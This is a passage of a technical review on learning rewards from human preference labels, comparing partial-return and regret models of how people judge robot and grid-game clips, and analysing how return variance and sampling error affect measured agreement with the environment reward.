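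The instructions for the Reacher, a jointed arm that has to bring its tip to a target, also set a standard that differs from a sum of rewards. They state that being near the target for a while and far from it for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. The main term of the Reacher's reward is the negative of the distance to the target. An arm that spends half a clip on the target and half 20 centimetres away therefore gets the same total from this term as one that stays 10 centimetres away throughout, but the labeller has to prefer the steady arm.

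Labels that follow such rules are deliberate and consistent with the instructions, but some of them will count as errors when scored against the return.

### Return and success

For tasks with a definite goal, researchers often record success separately from return. In a door-opening task, for example, a robot arm may also receive reward for reaching the handle or pulling the door partway open. An arm that holds the handle for a whole episode could then collect a high return without opening the door. A viewer who wants the door open would rank it below an arm that moved aimlessly and collected little reward before opening the door at the end.

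But a low success rate does not prove that the reward or the labels described the wrong goal. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained agents on six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and scored them by success. Instead of asking people to compare recorded clips, they trained an agent that succeeded every time and used its estimates of future reward to decide which of two clips contained the better decisions. On the door task, four learning methods that used these labels succeeded in only 17% to 59% of trials, depending on the method and the data. Because the labels came from an agent that always opened the door, much of the failure must have come from the learning, from errors in the estimates, or from the clips, some of which were recorded from agents that succeeded only 20% of the time. Cho and colleagues warn that their labels may be noisy.

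### Summed reward or quality of decisions

So far, the viewer and the return have differed over what is good. They can also differ when both use exactly the same reward, because a person may not judge a clip by adding up the rewards in it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, compare several accounts of how people choose. In the usual one, they prefer the clip with the higher partial return. In the main rival account, they prefer the clip with the lower regret:

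regret = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)].

V\*(s) is the highest total reward that any agent could expect to collect from state s onwards. Q\*(s, a) is the highest total it could expect if it first took action a. Each term is therefore what one action gave away, and a clip with only optimal actions has zero regret. If every action has a predictable result, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

regret = V\*(first state) − [partial return + V\*(last state)].

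In a simple example, a vehicle is on a straight road, five moves from its goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the episode. One coin, worth 1, lies on the road behind the vehicle and can be collected once. The best plan is to drive straight to the goal, for a total reward of 50 − 5 = 45.

| | Clip A: three moves towards the goal | Clip B: three moves away from it, over the coin |
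|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Moves left to the goal | 2 | 8 |
| Best total still available | 48 | 42 |
| Regret | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 | 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5 |

B's partial return is higher by 1, so a Bradley–Terry judge who compares partial returns would choose B 73% of the time. A's regret is lower by 5, so a Bradley–Terry judge who compares regret would choose A more than 99% of the time. Both judges use the same reward function, but only the second counts the value of the vehicle's final position.

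When two clips start in the same state, the starting value cancels, and partial return and regret can rank the clips differently only because regret also counts the value of the final state. If both clips also run to the end of the episode, no further reward can be collected, so the two measures give the same order. The problem therefore arises with short clips, which are what most labellers see.

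On the Hopper, one second is 125 steps. In that time, a hopper that lunges forward at 3 metres per second collects a return of about 500, and one that hops steadily at 2 metres per second collects about 375. If the lunge has made a fall unavoidable, the lunging hopper will collect almost nothing more, while the steady one could collect over 2,600 in the remaining seven seconds. The steady hopper then has much lower regret, despite its lower partial return. Marking down a walker that is about to fall, as Kim and colleagues instructed, is closer to judging by regret.

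Partial return is least informative when the reward comes late. In a Meta-World task where the arm picks an object out of a bin, Cho and colleagues found that most of the reward comes on completion. Two early clips can therefore have almost equal partial returns, even if the arm is reaching for the object in one and moving away from it in the other. Regret was spread more evenly over the steps.

### People who know the reward

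To find out which account describes people better, researchers need judges who share a known reward function. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox and colleagues (2022) taught participants one through a task in which they drove a delivery vehicle around a small grid. A move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the episode. The participants practised on small maps and then chose between pairs of short paths. Regret fitted their choices better than partial return did, and rewards learned under the regret account were closer to the one participants had been taught.

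Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the earlier one, used the same game to test whether people can be led to switch from one criterion to the other. Each experiment had a control group that nobody tried to influence, and these groups provide a further test of the two accounts. In two of the experiments, the control groups saw pairs from the same set of 500 and answered the same question, "Which path do you prefer?" Most paths were three moves long. The rule that people choose the path with the higher partial return predicted 53.7% of choices in one group and 54.8% in the other, while the rule that they choose the path with the lower regret predicted 68.8% and 69.9%.

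The two groups had only ten and nine members, but no one was in both, and their results are almost identical. Even with a reward they had been taught, participants picked the path with the higher sum only slightly more often than chance. Ties may explain some of this. Most moves have a reward of −1, so many three-move paths have equal partial returns, and partial return does not predict a choice between them. But ties cannot be the main reason, because partial return predicted 75.5% of choices in another group that saw the same set of pairs after learning to judge by partial return.

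### Moving people from one criterion to another

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried four ways of influencing how participants chose between paths. In the first, the screen showed each path's partial return or its regret, but participants weren't told to use the number. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two and practised choosing by it. In the third, they had the same training but then moved to a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. The fourth changed only the question, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret.

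The table shows the share of choices that each criterion predicted, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to move towards that criterion.

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
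| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All four methods moved people significantly towards partial return. Only two of them, showing the number and training in the same game, moved people significantly towards regret. Rewording the question had no clear effect in that direction; the paper's summary lists a slight gain in accuracy from rewording, but its detailed figures show a slight fall. Fewer methods may have worked for regret because people already lean towards it and so have less room to move. When the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit, rewording the question did not shift people significantly towards the intended criterion.

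After the new game, participants also answered questions on a seven-point scale. Those trained on partial return rated their ability to calculate it at 6.0, while those trained on regret rated theirs at 4.6. But when asked how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, the regret group averaged 6.6 and the partial return group 4.8. People found regret harder to calculate but more convincing, which suggests that their preference for it is more than a side effect of the interface.

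The significance tests behind these results treat each choice as a separate observation, although in the last three experiments about ten people per group made up to 50 choices each. One person's unusual habit affects all of their answers, so the p-values overstate the evidence. The researchers also excluded many participants for failing a comprehension test or preferring a path that ended at the sheep. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the remaining groups may differ in more than their training.

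The experiment with the questions is still relevant to the robot studies. Changing a few words raised the match with partial return by about ten percentage points. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which also steers people towards partial return. Contractors who weren't given this instruction might have agreed with the return less often, even with the same preferences and eyesight.

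Closer agreement with partial return did not always produce a better learned reward. In the first training experiment, rewards fitted to the labels of people trained on partial return performed poorly. This was probably because comparing equally long clips gives no information about a constant reward per step, such as the Hopper's survival bonus, however closely the labels follow partial return. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a path that ended early. The learned rewards improved after the researchers added 50 program-labelled pairs in which one path reached the goal early.

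### What the judge expects to happen next

Regret is calculated as if the best possible agent takes over when the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people instead imagine the agent they are watching carrying on, with whatever abilities they believe it has. Its example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one who makes mistakes, even if the clip shows no mistake.

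In their account, a judge scores each action by its advantage under the imagined policy b:

advantage = Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s).

Q_b(s, a) is what the imagined agent would collect on average after taking action a, and V_b(s) is what it would collect on average if it chose its own action. If b is the best possible policy, the score is the regret with its sign reversed, so the regret account is a special case of this one. Two judges who both understand the reward correctly can prefer different actions because they expect the agent to act differently afterwards. Suppose a risky action leads to a point where the agent will either win 1 or lose 1, while a safe action always gives 0. A judge who thinks the agent will make the losing move 30% of the time values the risky action at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and prefers it. A judge who puts the figure at 60% values the risky action at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and prefers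 the safe one.

The researchers tested the idea by showing people 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Each pair showed two legal drives along the same route, one faster and one more cautious. The faster drive would be dangerous if the car carried it out imperfectly. Before judging, one group watched a video of the car driving well and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

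Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). Assuming no ties, this delta means that a random person from the crash group would lean further towards caution than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis used only answers in which participants reported extremely high confidence, so the result may not hold for the doubtful choices that make up much of an ordinary dataset.

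Dandekar and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the agent's abilities affect preferences. The written comments support this, since people who had watched the crash described the car as less capable. But watching a crash may also remind people how bad crashes are and make them value safety more, whatever they believe about the car. The study cannot fully separate these two explanations. Everyone compared the same clips, and any fixed reward formula would have given those clips the same returns for every viewer. A video that was not part of any pair could therefore have changed how often people agreed with such a return.

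The researchers also used simulated labels to test whether a judge should assume a perfect agent. An agent crossed a 7 × 7 grid to a goal worth 200, past two cliff squares worth −200 each. It took a random action with a fixed probability, and the simulated judge's assumption about that probability could be right or wrong. When the agent never acted at random, a judge who knew this led to an average return of 7.9, and one who assumed 50% random actions led to 3.5. When the agent acted at random half the time, a judge who knew this led to −7.4, and one who assumed a perfect agent led to −8.5. With 10% random actions, however, the judge who wrongly assumed a perfect agent led to a higher return (3.1) than the judge who assumed the correct probability (1.5).

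Cho and colleagues offer another version, in which the policy that produced the clip continues afterwards. The accounts differ mainly in which policy they assume will act once the clip ends.

| Account | Score for each action | Who acts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | r(s, a) | nobody, since only the clip counts |
| Regret | Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) | the best possible agent |
| Belief-based | Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s) | the agent that the judge imagines |
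| Policy-labelled | Q_π(s, a) − V\*(s) | the agent π that made the clip |

If a hopper has moved fast and ends its clip leaning ten degrees forward, just inside the limit of about 11 degrees, its partial return is high. Its regret may also be low if a perfect controller could still keep it from falling. A viewer who has watched this hopper fall twenty times will expect it to fall again and may prefer a slower, upright one. If the hopper's policy does fall from this position, the policy-labelled score is low too. Cho and colleagues used simulated labels, so their results show what a learning method can do with the extra information, but not whether people judge this way.

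### Mistake or different question?

A person may choose the clip with the lower return because they made a mistake comparing the rewards, or because they correctly judged something the return does not measure. The delivery game provides evidence for both explanations.

Mistakes were common even in this game, which has only half a dozen rules. In the experiment with the reworded questions, the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants for poor comprehension or inattention. The remaining participants who were trained to choose by partial return still departed from it in about a quarter of their choices. A labeller who watches a jointed robot for a second or two has a harder task and usually takes no comprehension test.

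But mistakes cannot explain all of the disagreement with partial return. Regret predicted more of the choices than partial return did in all four control groups, and its lead was 13 to 15 percentage points in the three that answered "Which path do you prefer?" If people had been trying to compare sums and sometimes made mistakes, partial return should have predicted their choices best. At least part of the disagreement is therefore systematic. Paying more attention would not remove that part and might even increase it, because attentive viewers would see more clearly where each path leads.

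This distinction affects how a researcher should use the labels. If the disagreement is error, the researcher can reasonably collect more labels per pair and take the majority, or assume a fixed error rate as in the 2017 method. If people are judging the final position, a majority vote makes the supposed error more consistent, and the learning method will reward the final position as if it were part of the clip's own reward. This may do no harm when the reward is used to steer an agent, since a reward for getting into good positions can help it learn, but it is wrong as a measurement of what the person values at each step.

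None of the simulated teachers in *B-Pref* judges by regret, because they all start from summed reward. A teacher that did would disagree with the partial return systematically, especially on clips that end just before something important happens.

### From grids to robots

It is uncertain how much of this applies to continuous control. On the grid, researchers can calculate the best possible total from every square. For a Hopper they would have to estimate it with a trained network, as Cho and colleagues did for the robot arm, and errors in the estimate would look like people judging by something other than regret. The delivery players also knew the exact value of each object, whereas someone who has read two sentences about a walking robot has no numbers to add up. Partial return may describe such a viewer's judgements even less well, or the viewer may judge by something simpler than partial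 return or regret, such as the distance covered.

The choice between partial return and regret matters less for these robots because their rewards arrive at every step, unlike a delivery bonus at the end. When two hoppers are both in a stable rhythm, each will probably perform about as well after the clip as during it, so partial return and regret will usually rank the two clips the same way. The rankings differ near falls, recoveries and changes of direction. These moments become rarer as training progresses, so people's agreement with the return could change as the agent improves, even if they never change how they judge.

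Differences in starting position complicate comparisons between robot clips, which usually begin in different states. In all but one of the delivery experiments, both paths began on the same square. Suppose one walker starts on the floor and pushes itself halfway up, while another starts upright and slowly sinks to the same height. The sinking walker has the higher partial return because it was taller for most of the clip. But the rising walker has the lower regret, and many people would probably call it the better example of standing. Such preferences would fit what Metcalf and colleagues found on the standing task, where participants increasingly agreed with one another but matched the return less than on any other task. This is a guess, because the study did not record people's reasons for their choices.

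The driving study used clips of continuous movement, but it compared groups of people with each other, not with a return. A more direct test would use pairs of robot clips with equal partial returns, one ending in a stable posture and the other just before an unavoidable fall. A simulator can restart from the last frame of each clip to show what follows. If people judge only by the reward within the clip, they should split evenly between the two. If they mostly choose the stable robot, they must be giving weight to its final posture in a way that the sum of rewards does not.

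## How variance in returns affects measured agreement

The agreement rate depends on how much the returns vary, as well as on how people judge. A person who values exactly what the reward formula measures could judge the same way in two studies and agree with the return on 85% of pairs in one but 65% in the other. The term "return variance" can mean two things.

The more a policy's returns vary between episodes, the less people can learn from a single episode about which of two policies is better. Returns also vary across all the trajectories that people judge, which may come from many policies. A wider spread here makes it easier to tell which of two trajectories has the higher return.

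### Two kinds of spread

These tasks have few sources of randomness. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, model the physics as deterministic, so the same state and torques always lead to the same next state. The environment varies only the starting position, within a small range, but many policies add noise to their actions. Either source can have a large effect on a legged robot, because a slightly different landing may lead to a fall several steps later. On the Hopper a fall ends the episode, so the returns of one policy can form two clusters, one for full episodes and one for early falls.

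How much returns vary across the judged clips depends mainly on which clips the researcher chooses. They may all come from one well-trained agent or range from random flailing to expert running.

Suppose policy A has an average return of 3,000 and policy B has an average return of 2,600. A person watches one whole episode of each and chooses the one they think had the higher return, but their estimate of each return has a random error with a standard deviation of 400. If returns and errors are normally distributed, the person's choices are as follows.

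| Standard deviation across episodes of each policy | Picks the episode with the higher return | Picks the episode from the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75% | 74% |
| 800 | 86% | 62% |

The wider spread in returns creates more pairs with a large gap, and in those pairs the person correctly picks the episode with the higher return. But in many of them, the worse policy happened to produce the better episode. The agreement rate therefore rises even as the person's choices become less reliable for telling which policy is better.

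None of the studies of human labels described so far varied the spread of returns and measured agreement at each level. These calculations and those that follow therefore rest on stated assumptions, not experimental findings.

### One episode per policy

Let R₁ and R₂ be the returns of single episodes from two policies with means μ₁ and μ₂, where μ₁ is the higher, and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If the returns are independent and follow bell curves, so does their difference, with a mean of μ₁ − μ₂ and a variance of σ₁² + σ₂². The better policy therefore has the better episode with probability

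P(R₁ > R₂) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With means of 3,000 and 2,600 and standard deviations of 800, this is Φ(0.35), or 64%. Someone who always picked the higher-return episode would agree with the return on every pair and still favour the worse policy 36% of the time. Averaging n episodes of each policy divides both variances by n. With 10 episodes of each, the better policy comes out ahead 87% of the time, and with 20, 94%.

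Early falls can make a single comparison wrong more often than right. Suppose a steady hopper always earns 2,600. A faster one earns 3,000 when it stays up, but in one episode out of five it falls after 200 steps and earns 600. Its mean is 0.8 × 3,000 + 0.2 × 600 = 2,520, so the steady hopper is better on average, but the faster one wins four out of five single comparisons. The formula assumes that returns follow a bell curve, so it would put the steady hopper ahead 53% of the time instead of the true 20%. Averages of ten episodes rank the steady hopper first 62% of the time, and averages of 100 episodes do so 81% of the time.

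Falls are even less likely to appear in short clips. If a researcher cuts the faster hopper's episodes into one-second clips, only about 3% of the clips contain a fall. A person who sees only clips without a fall has little reason to prefer the steady hopper, unless the faster one looks unstable.

### Agreement depends on the set of trajectories

For pairs of trajectories, suppose the returns in the set follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and a person perceives each return with an independent error of standard deviation n. The true difference between two returns and the difference the person perceives then have a correlation of

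ρ = s / √(s² + n²),

and the person agrees with the return whenever the two differences have the same sign. For bell curves, this happens with probability

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π.

The formula can be understood by plotting each pair as a point, with the true difference on one axis and the difference between the person's two errors on the other, and scaling the axes so that the cloud of points is round. Every direction from the centre is then equally likely. The person chooses wrongly when the difference in errors has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger in size. These pairs lie in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(n/s). If s is 800 and n is 400, each wedge covers 26.6 degrees of a 180-degree half-circle, so the person is wrong on 15% of pairs and agrees with the return on 85%. If s is 200 and n is still 400, the angle grows to 63.4 degrees and agreement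 falls to 65%.

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. For example, height correlates less strongly with success at basketball among professionals than in the whole population, because nearly all professionals are tall.

The mix of trajectories has a similar effect when returns form clusters. Kim and colleagues drew their pairs at random, and some of their datasets contain equal amounts of expert and partially trained behaviour, so half of all pairs in those datasets contain one trajectory of each kind. If a person agrees with the return on 95% of these mixed pairs and on 65% of the others, the overall rate is 80%. If one trajectory in ten came from an expert, 18% of pairs would be mixed and the same person's overall rate would be 70%.

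### How much returns vary in practice

Researchers first studied return variance because it made algorithms hard to compare. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained ten HalfCheetah agents with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines every random choice in a run. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) reports the same problem on the same robot. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so one such split shows that this can happen but not how often. The amount of variance also depends on the task. With PPO, a common training algorithm, Henderson and colleagues report a 95% interval for the mean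 return of 2,589 to 2,847 on the Hopper and 1,920 to 4,165 on the HalfCheetah.

Those figures describe differences between training runs. *Let's Play Again* (2019) examined how much the results of individual trained agents vary, though on Atari video games. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, separated the two sources for agents that learned control tasks from camera images. With R training runs and E episodes of each, they show that

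variance of the average score = (variance across runs) / R + (variance across episodes) / (R × E).

They estimated both variances from ten runs of ten episodes on five tasks, where returns range from 0 to 1,000. The table gives these variances as standard deviations. Its last two columns, which are not from the paper, show the results of applying the arcsine formula to two randomly chosen agents, where s is the spread across agents and n is the spread across episodes.

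| Task | Spread across episodes of one agent | Spread across trained agents | Right order from one episode each | Right order from ten episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (walk) | 44 | 283 | 95% | 98% |
| Hopper (hop) | 21 | 99 | 93% | 98% |
| Acrobot (swing up) | 106 | 76 | 70% | 87% |
| Finger (turn, hard) | 379 | 235 | 68% | 85% |
| Reacher (hard) | 420 | 188 | 63% | 80% |

One episode per agent is nearly enough for the Walker but far too little for the Reacher. The percentages are rough because these returns do not closely follow normal distributions. The five tasks are also not typical, since Bjorck and colleagues picked them for their high variance.

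They conclude that running 100 episodes instead of ten would gain little, since even on the Reacher the standard deviation of the final score is only about 20% higher with ten. That is right for comparing algorithms, because differences between training runs remain however many episodes each agent plays. But when comparing two particular agents, only the variation between episodes matters. For a Reacher agent, running 100 episodes instead of ten reduces the standard error of its average return from 133 to 42.

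On the Walker, a few runs that never learned to walk caused much of the spread across agents. Bjorck and colleagues traced such failures partly to network outputs so large that learning stalled. Their fixes, chiefly rescaling the network's internal features, cut the standard deviation across Walker runs from 350 to 6. A better algorithm can therefore lower measured agreement, because agents with similar scores are harder to rank. By the arcsine formula, a person who perceives each agent's score with an error of 40 would order two agents correctly 96% of the time before the fixes and 55% after.

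How researchers summarise returns also matters. According to Bjorck and colleagues, a 2021 study by Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, because extreme runs affect it less. Bjorck and colleagues avoided it because they were studying the extremes. For the hopper that falls in one episode out of five, the interquartile mean would be 3,000, the same as if it never fell.

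### Policies on the edge of falling

Rahn and colleagues measured how much a policy's return changes after one more training update. They took 600 policies from three algorithms, applied 1,000 different updates to each, and ran every updated policy for 1,000 steps. On the Ant task, policies with similar average returns differed widely in how much their returns varied across updates. For some policies, up to roughly 10% of updates cut the return to less than half its most common value.

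The cause was usually a sudden misstep. A failing robot collected reward at almost the same rate as a successful one until it stumbled. In Walker2d the stumble ended the episode, while in HalfCheetah the robot got stuck and sometimes recovered later. In a Hopper example, two policies had similar returns but moved quite differently. One had a curved gait that was faster but prone to failure, while the other stayed upright and was stable. A viewer who followed Kim and colleagues' instruction to mark down unsteady landings would probably prefer the upright one.

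Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, repeated the measurement with PPO. The standard deviation of returns after one update was 106 on Ant, 234 on Hopper, 265 on HalfCheetah and 799 on Walker2d. They then penalised policies whose predicted returns had heavy tails, which reduced the standard deviation to 196 on Walker2d but increased it to 413 on HalfCheetah.

These spreads are measured across slightly different policies, so they cannot be used as σ in the formula for comparing two fixed policies. They are relevant to human labels, because preference-based learning usually takes its clips from an agent that is still training. Two clips in the same round may come from policies only a few updates apart but have very different returns.

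### Does shrinking spread explain the late fall in agreement?

As an agent improves, its clips may become more alike. If the spread of their returns shrank from 800 to 200, agreement would fall from 85% to 65% even if people judged the clips in the same way. This could explain why the crowd's judgements in Metcalf and colleagues' study agreed with the return less often in the last two rounds of the walking task.

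If this explanation is right, people should also agree with one another less often as the spread of returns shrinks. If two people perceive the same returns with independent errors, the correlation between the differences they perceive is ρ², and they make the same choice on 1/2 + arcsin(ρ²)/π of pairs. When the spread shrinks from 800 to 200, this predicted rate falls from 80% to 56%. But agreement among Metcalf and colleagues' participants rose during training, and matching with the return fell late only on walking. Shrinking spread is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though it could still contribute. A better test would need the spread of returns among the clips in each round, which the paper does not report.

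Rising agreement among people fits better with a shared criterion that differs from the return. Suppose the returns have a spread of 200, everyone also responds to another quality of the movement with a spread of 400, and individual errors have a spread of 100. People then agree with one another on 90% of pairs and with the return on 64%.

Comparing how often people agree with one another and with the return gives a check that does not depend on bell curves. If each person must choose one of two clips and independently picks the higher-return clip with probability p, where p is at least one half, two people make the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never more than p. For example, people who are each right 80% of the time agree with one another only 68% of the time. If people agree with one another more often than with the return, independent mistakes cannot fully explain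 their disagreement with the return.

Independent mistakes are an even weaker explanation for the low agreement when the judgement is a majority vote. If returns have a spread of only 200 and individual errors are 400, one person agrees with the return on 65% of pairs, but the majority of fifty such people would agree on about 89%. In the first round, the crowd's majority agreed with the return on only 58% to 75% of pairs. Ties probably do not explain the whole shortfall on running.

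The choice of pairs may have contributed to the sharp fall in matching between the first and second rounds for standing and running. Metcalf and colleagues trained several reward networks and sent the crowd the pairs on which these networks disagreed most. In the first round the networks had seen no labels, so their disagreement had little to do with the task. From the second round on, this method would favour pairs that were hard to judge from the labels collected so far. A random sample of pairs from each round would show whether the fall came from the selection.

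### The ceiling that unreliable measures impose

When a study correlates human ratings of policies with their returns, random error in either measure lowers the result. The classical formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the returns),

where reliability is the share of a measure's variance that would recur if somebody measured again. By Bjorck and colleagues' figures, the return of one Reacher episode has a reliability of 0.17 as a measure of the agent. Even a person who knew every agent's true average could not expect a correlation above √0.17 = 0.41 with single-episode returns. With ten episodes per agent, the ceiling rises to 0.82. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, it falls back to 0.58, so an observed correlation of 0.58 could reflect perfect underlying agreement.

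Variance in returns limits measured agreement only when a return is used to represent a policy. The return of a recorded trajectory is exact, so in comparisons of whole trajectories only the human judgements are unreliable.

Dividing an observed correlation by its ceiling and reporting the result as the true correlation is risky with few policies, because errors in the reliability estimates can push the result above 1. Misperceptions that everyone shares also count as reliable, so the formula treats them as signal.

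### Lucky outcomes

A recorded return comes from one episode, but a person may be judging the expected return, which is the average over all the outcomes that could have occurred. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a delivery game in which tunnels have random exits, so a vehicle that enters one may come out on a sheep.

They distinguish regret, which measures decisions, from the change in expected return, which measures outcomes. In the notation used earlier for regret,

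change in expected return = partial return + V\*(last state) − V\*(first state) = luck − regret.

Luck in a trajectory is the sum of r + V\*(next state) − Q\*(s, a) over its steps, and its expected value is zero. In a deterministic environment luck is always zero, so the two criteria rank trajectories the same way.

Suppose a vehicle has an expected return of 40 if it stays on the road. It could instead enter a tunnel with three equally likely exits. Two give a return of 48, and at the third the vehicle hits a sheep, for a return of −50. The average is (48 + 48 − 50) / 3 = 15.3, so entering the tunnel lowers the expected return by 24.7. But a vehicle that takes one of the two good exits still ends up 8 ahead of one that stayed on the road. If a person compares these two trips by their outcomes, they will prefer the tunnel, which agrees with the recorded returns, but if they judge the decisions,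 they will prefer the road.

A policy that sometimes falls creates the same problem in robot simulators. Suppose viewers can see that the faster of two hoppers is unstable, and they always prefer the steady one. Their choices match the recorded returns on only 20% of pairs, but always match the expected returns, which are 2,600 for the steady hopper and 2,520 for the faster one. The study would report strong disagreement with the return, even though the viewers' choices were a better guide to average return than the return from a single episode.

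### Sampling error

An agreement rate from a limited number of pairs is also uncertain. For a rate p on N independent pairs, the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N). The first-round rates of Metcalf and colleagues, on 173 pairs, have these intervals:

| Task | Matching labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.71 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| Walk | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Run | 0.58 | 0.51 to 0.65 |

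The order of standing and walking could easily be due to chance, but the 17-point gap between walking and running is harder to explain that way. Because the crowd judged the same pairs for every task, the errors in the two rates may be correlated, but the gap is about 2.4 standard errors even under the least favourable correlation. With about 180 pairs per round and a rate near 75%, two rounds can differ by up to nine points through sampling error alone.

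The true intervals are probably wider still, because clips from the same episode or from neighbouring policies are not independent. A hundred pairs from five episodes contain less information than a hundred from 200 episodes. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. Bakshi and Bose made the same choice on all 73 robot-arm pairs that both of them decided, which is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 95%.

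Comparisons of policies often have fewer observations. Kim and colleagues trained eight Hopper agents per method and scored each over ten episodes. On one dataset, agents trained on the environment reward averaged 74 with a standard deviation of 41, which gives a 95% interval for the mean of about 39 to 108. Their Preference Transformer agents averaged 69 on the same data, so the comparison does not show which reward was better. Their human comparison of AntMaze agents used five episodes from each of eight training runs, which reduces the risk that one lucky episode or run decides the result.

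### A procedure for measuring agreement

A study could avoid most of these problems with the following steps.

1. Run each policy for at least 20 episodes from different starting positions and plot the returns before averaging them. If they form two clusters, report how often the robot falls and run more episodes, since 20 may contain only a few falls.
2. Sort candidate pairs of trajectories by the gap in their returns and draw the same number at random from each band. With a perceptual error of 400, the expected agreement is 57% at a gap of 100, 76% at 400 and 92% at 800, however wide the spread of the whole set. If agreement stays low even at large gaps, perceptual error of this size is not the reason.
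3. Have at least two people judge every pair without seeing the returns, and compare how often they agree with one another and with the return.
4. For trajectories, report the agreement rate and the share of ties in each band. Calculate the intervals by repeatedly resampling whole episodes or whole training runs instead of single pairs, so that related clips do not count as independent evidence.
5. For policies, show people several episodes of each and report how often they prefer one policy to the other, next to the difference in average return, with an interval for both. Where people consistently reject the policy with the higher recorded returns, run more episodes of both policies to check whether those returns were lucky.

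## Agents trained on human choices and scored by the return

Many papers on learning from human choices do not measure how often people agree with the return. Instead, they compare the returns of two agents, one trained on the choices and the other on the environment's reward. A gap between them can come from the labels, the reward network or the algorithm that trains the policy. A third agent, trained on synthetic labels generated from the return, helps identify the cause. If it also gets a lower return than the agent trained on the reward, something other than people's values must be causing the shortfall.

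### Eight robots and 700 comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained all three kinds of agent on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks were Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah, Ant, Reacher, and two in which a cart balances either one pole or two. People compared 700 pairs of 1.5-second clips for each task. Other agents learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels.

A quarter of the pairs showed an untrained agent. The rest were added during training, at a rate that fell by half over the first two million steps. The researchers had three reward networks predict the winners of ten times as many candidate pairs as needed, then showed people the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

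With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched those trained with the environment's reward on all eight tasks. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the Ant task, where human labels did clearly better.

These comparisons are rough. The results for synthetic labels average five runs, but each human result is a single run, and single runs of the same method can differ widely. One of the researchers labelled the Cheetah and the Reacher himself. On the Hopper, a contractor departed from the labelling schedule, which made the agent's progress irregular.

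Careless labelling alone could also halve the efficiency. If a label is wrong at random with probability e, the average signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, and it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to estimate a preference equally well. With e = 0.15, this is 1/0.49, or about twice as many. A labeller whose preferences match the environment return exactly, but who mislabels 15% of pairs, would therefore look about half as efficient as the synthetic labeller. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels often lagged behind synthetic ones in their video-game experiments too. They suggest labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of the contractors' work as causes, none of which concerns what people value.

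### How human labels can raise a return they do not copy

Christiano and colleagues attribute the result on the Ant to reward shaping, which means changing a reward so that an agent learns a task more easily. Their labellers put standing upright before speed. An ant has to stand before it can walk well, so a reward learned from these labels gives the agent credit for standing. The environment's reward had a similar bonus for standing, but it was less useful.

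Shaping can speed up learning without changing the goal. Let Φ(s) be a number that expresses how promising state s is, and add Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. Over a trajectory from s₀ to s_T, the intermediate terms cancel:

shaped return = return + Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If all episodes start in the same state and Φ is zero at the end, the addition changes every return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. But the agent receives a reward as soon as it reaches a better position, instead of waiting until that position leads to one.

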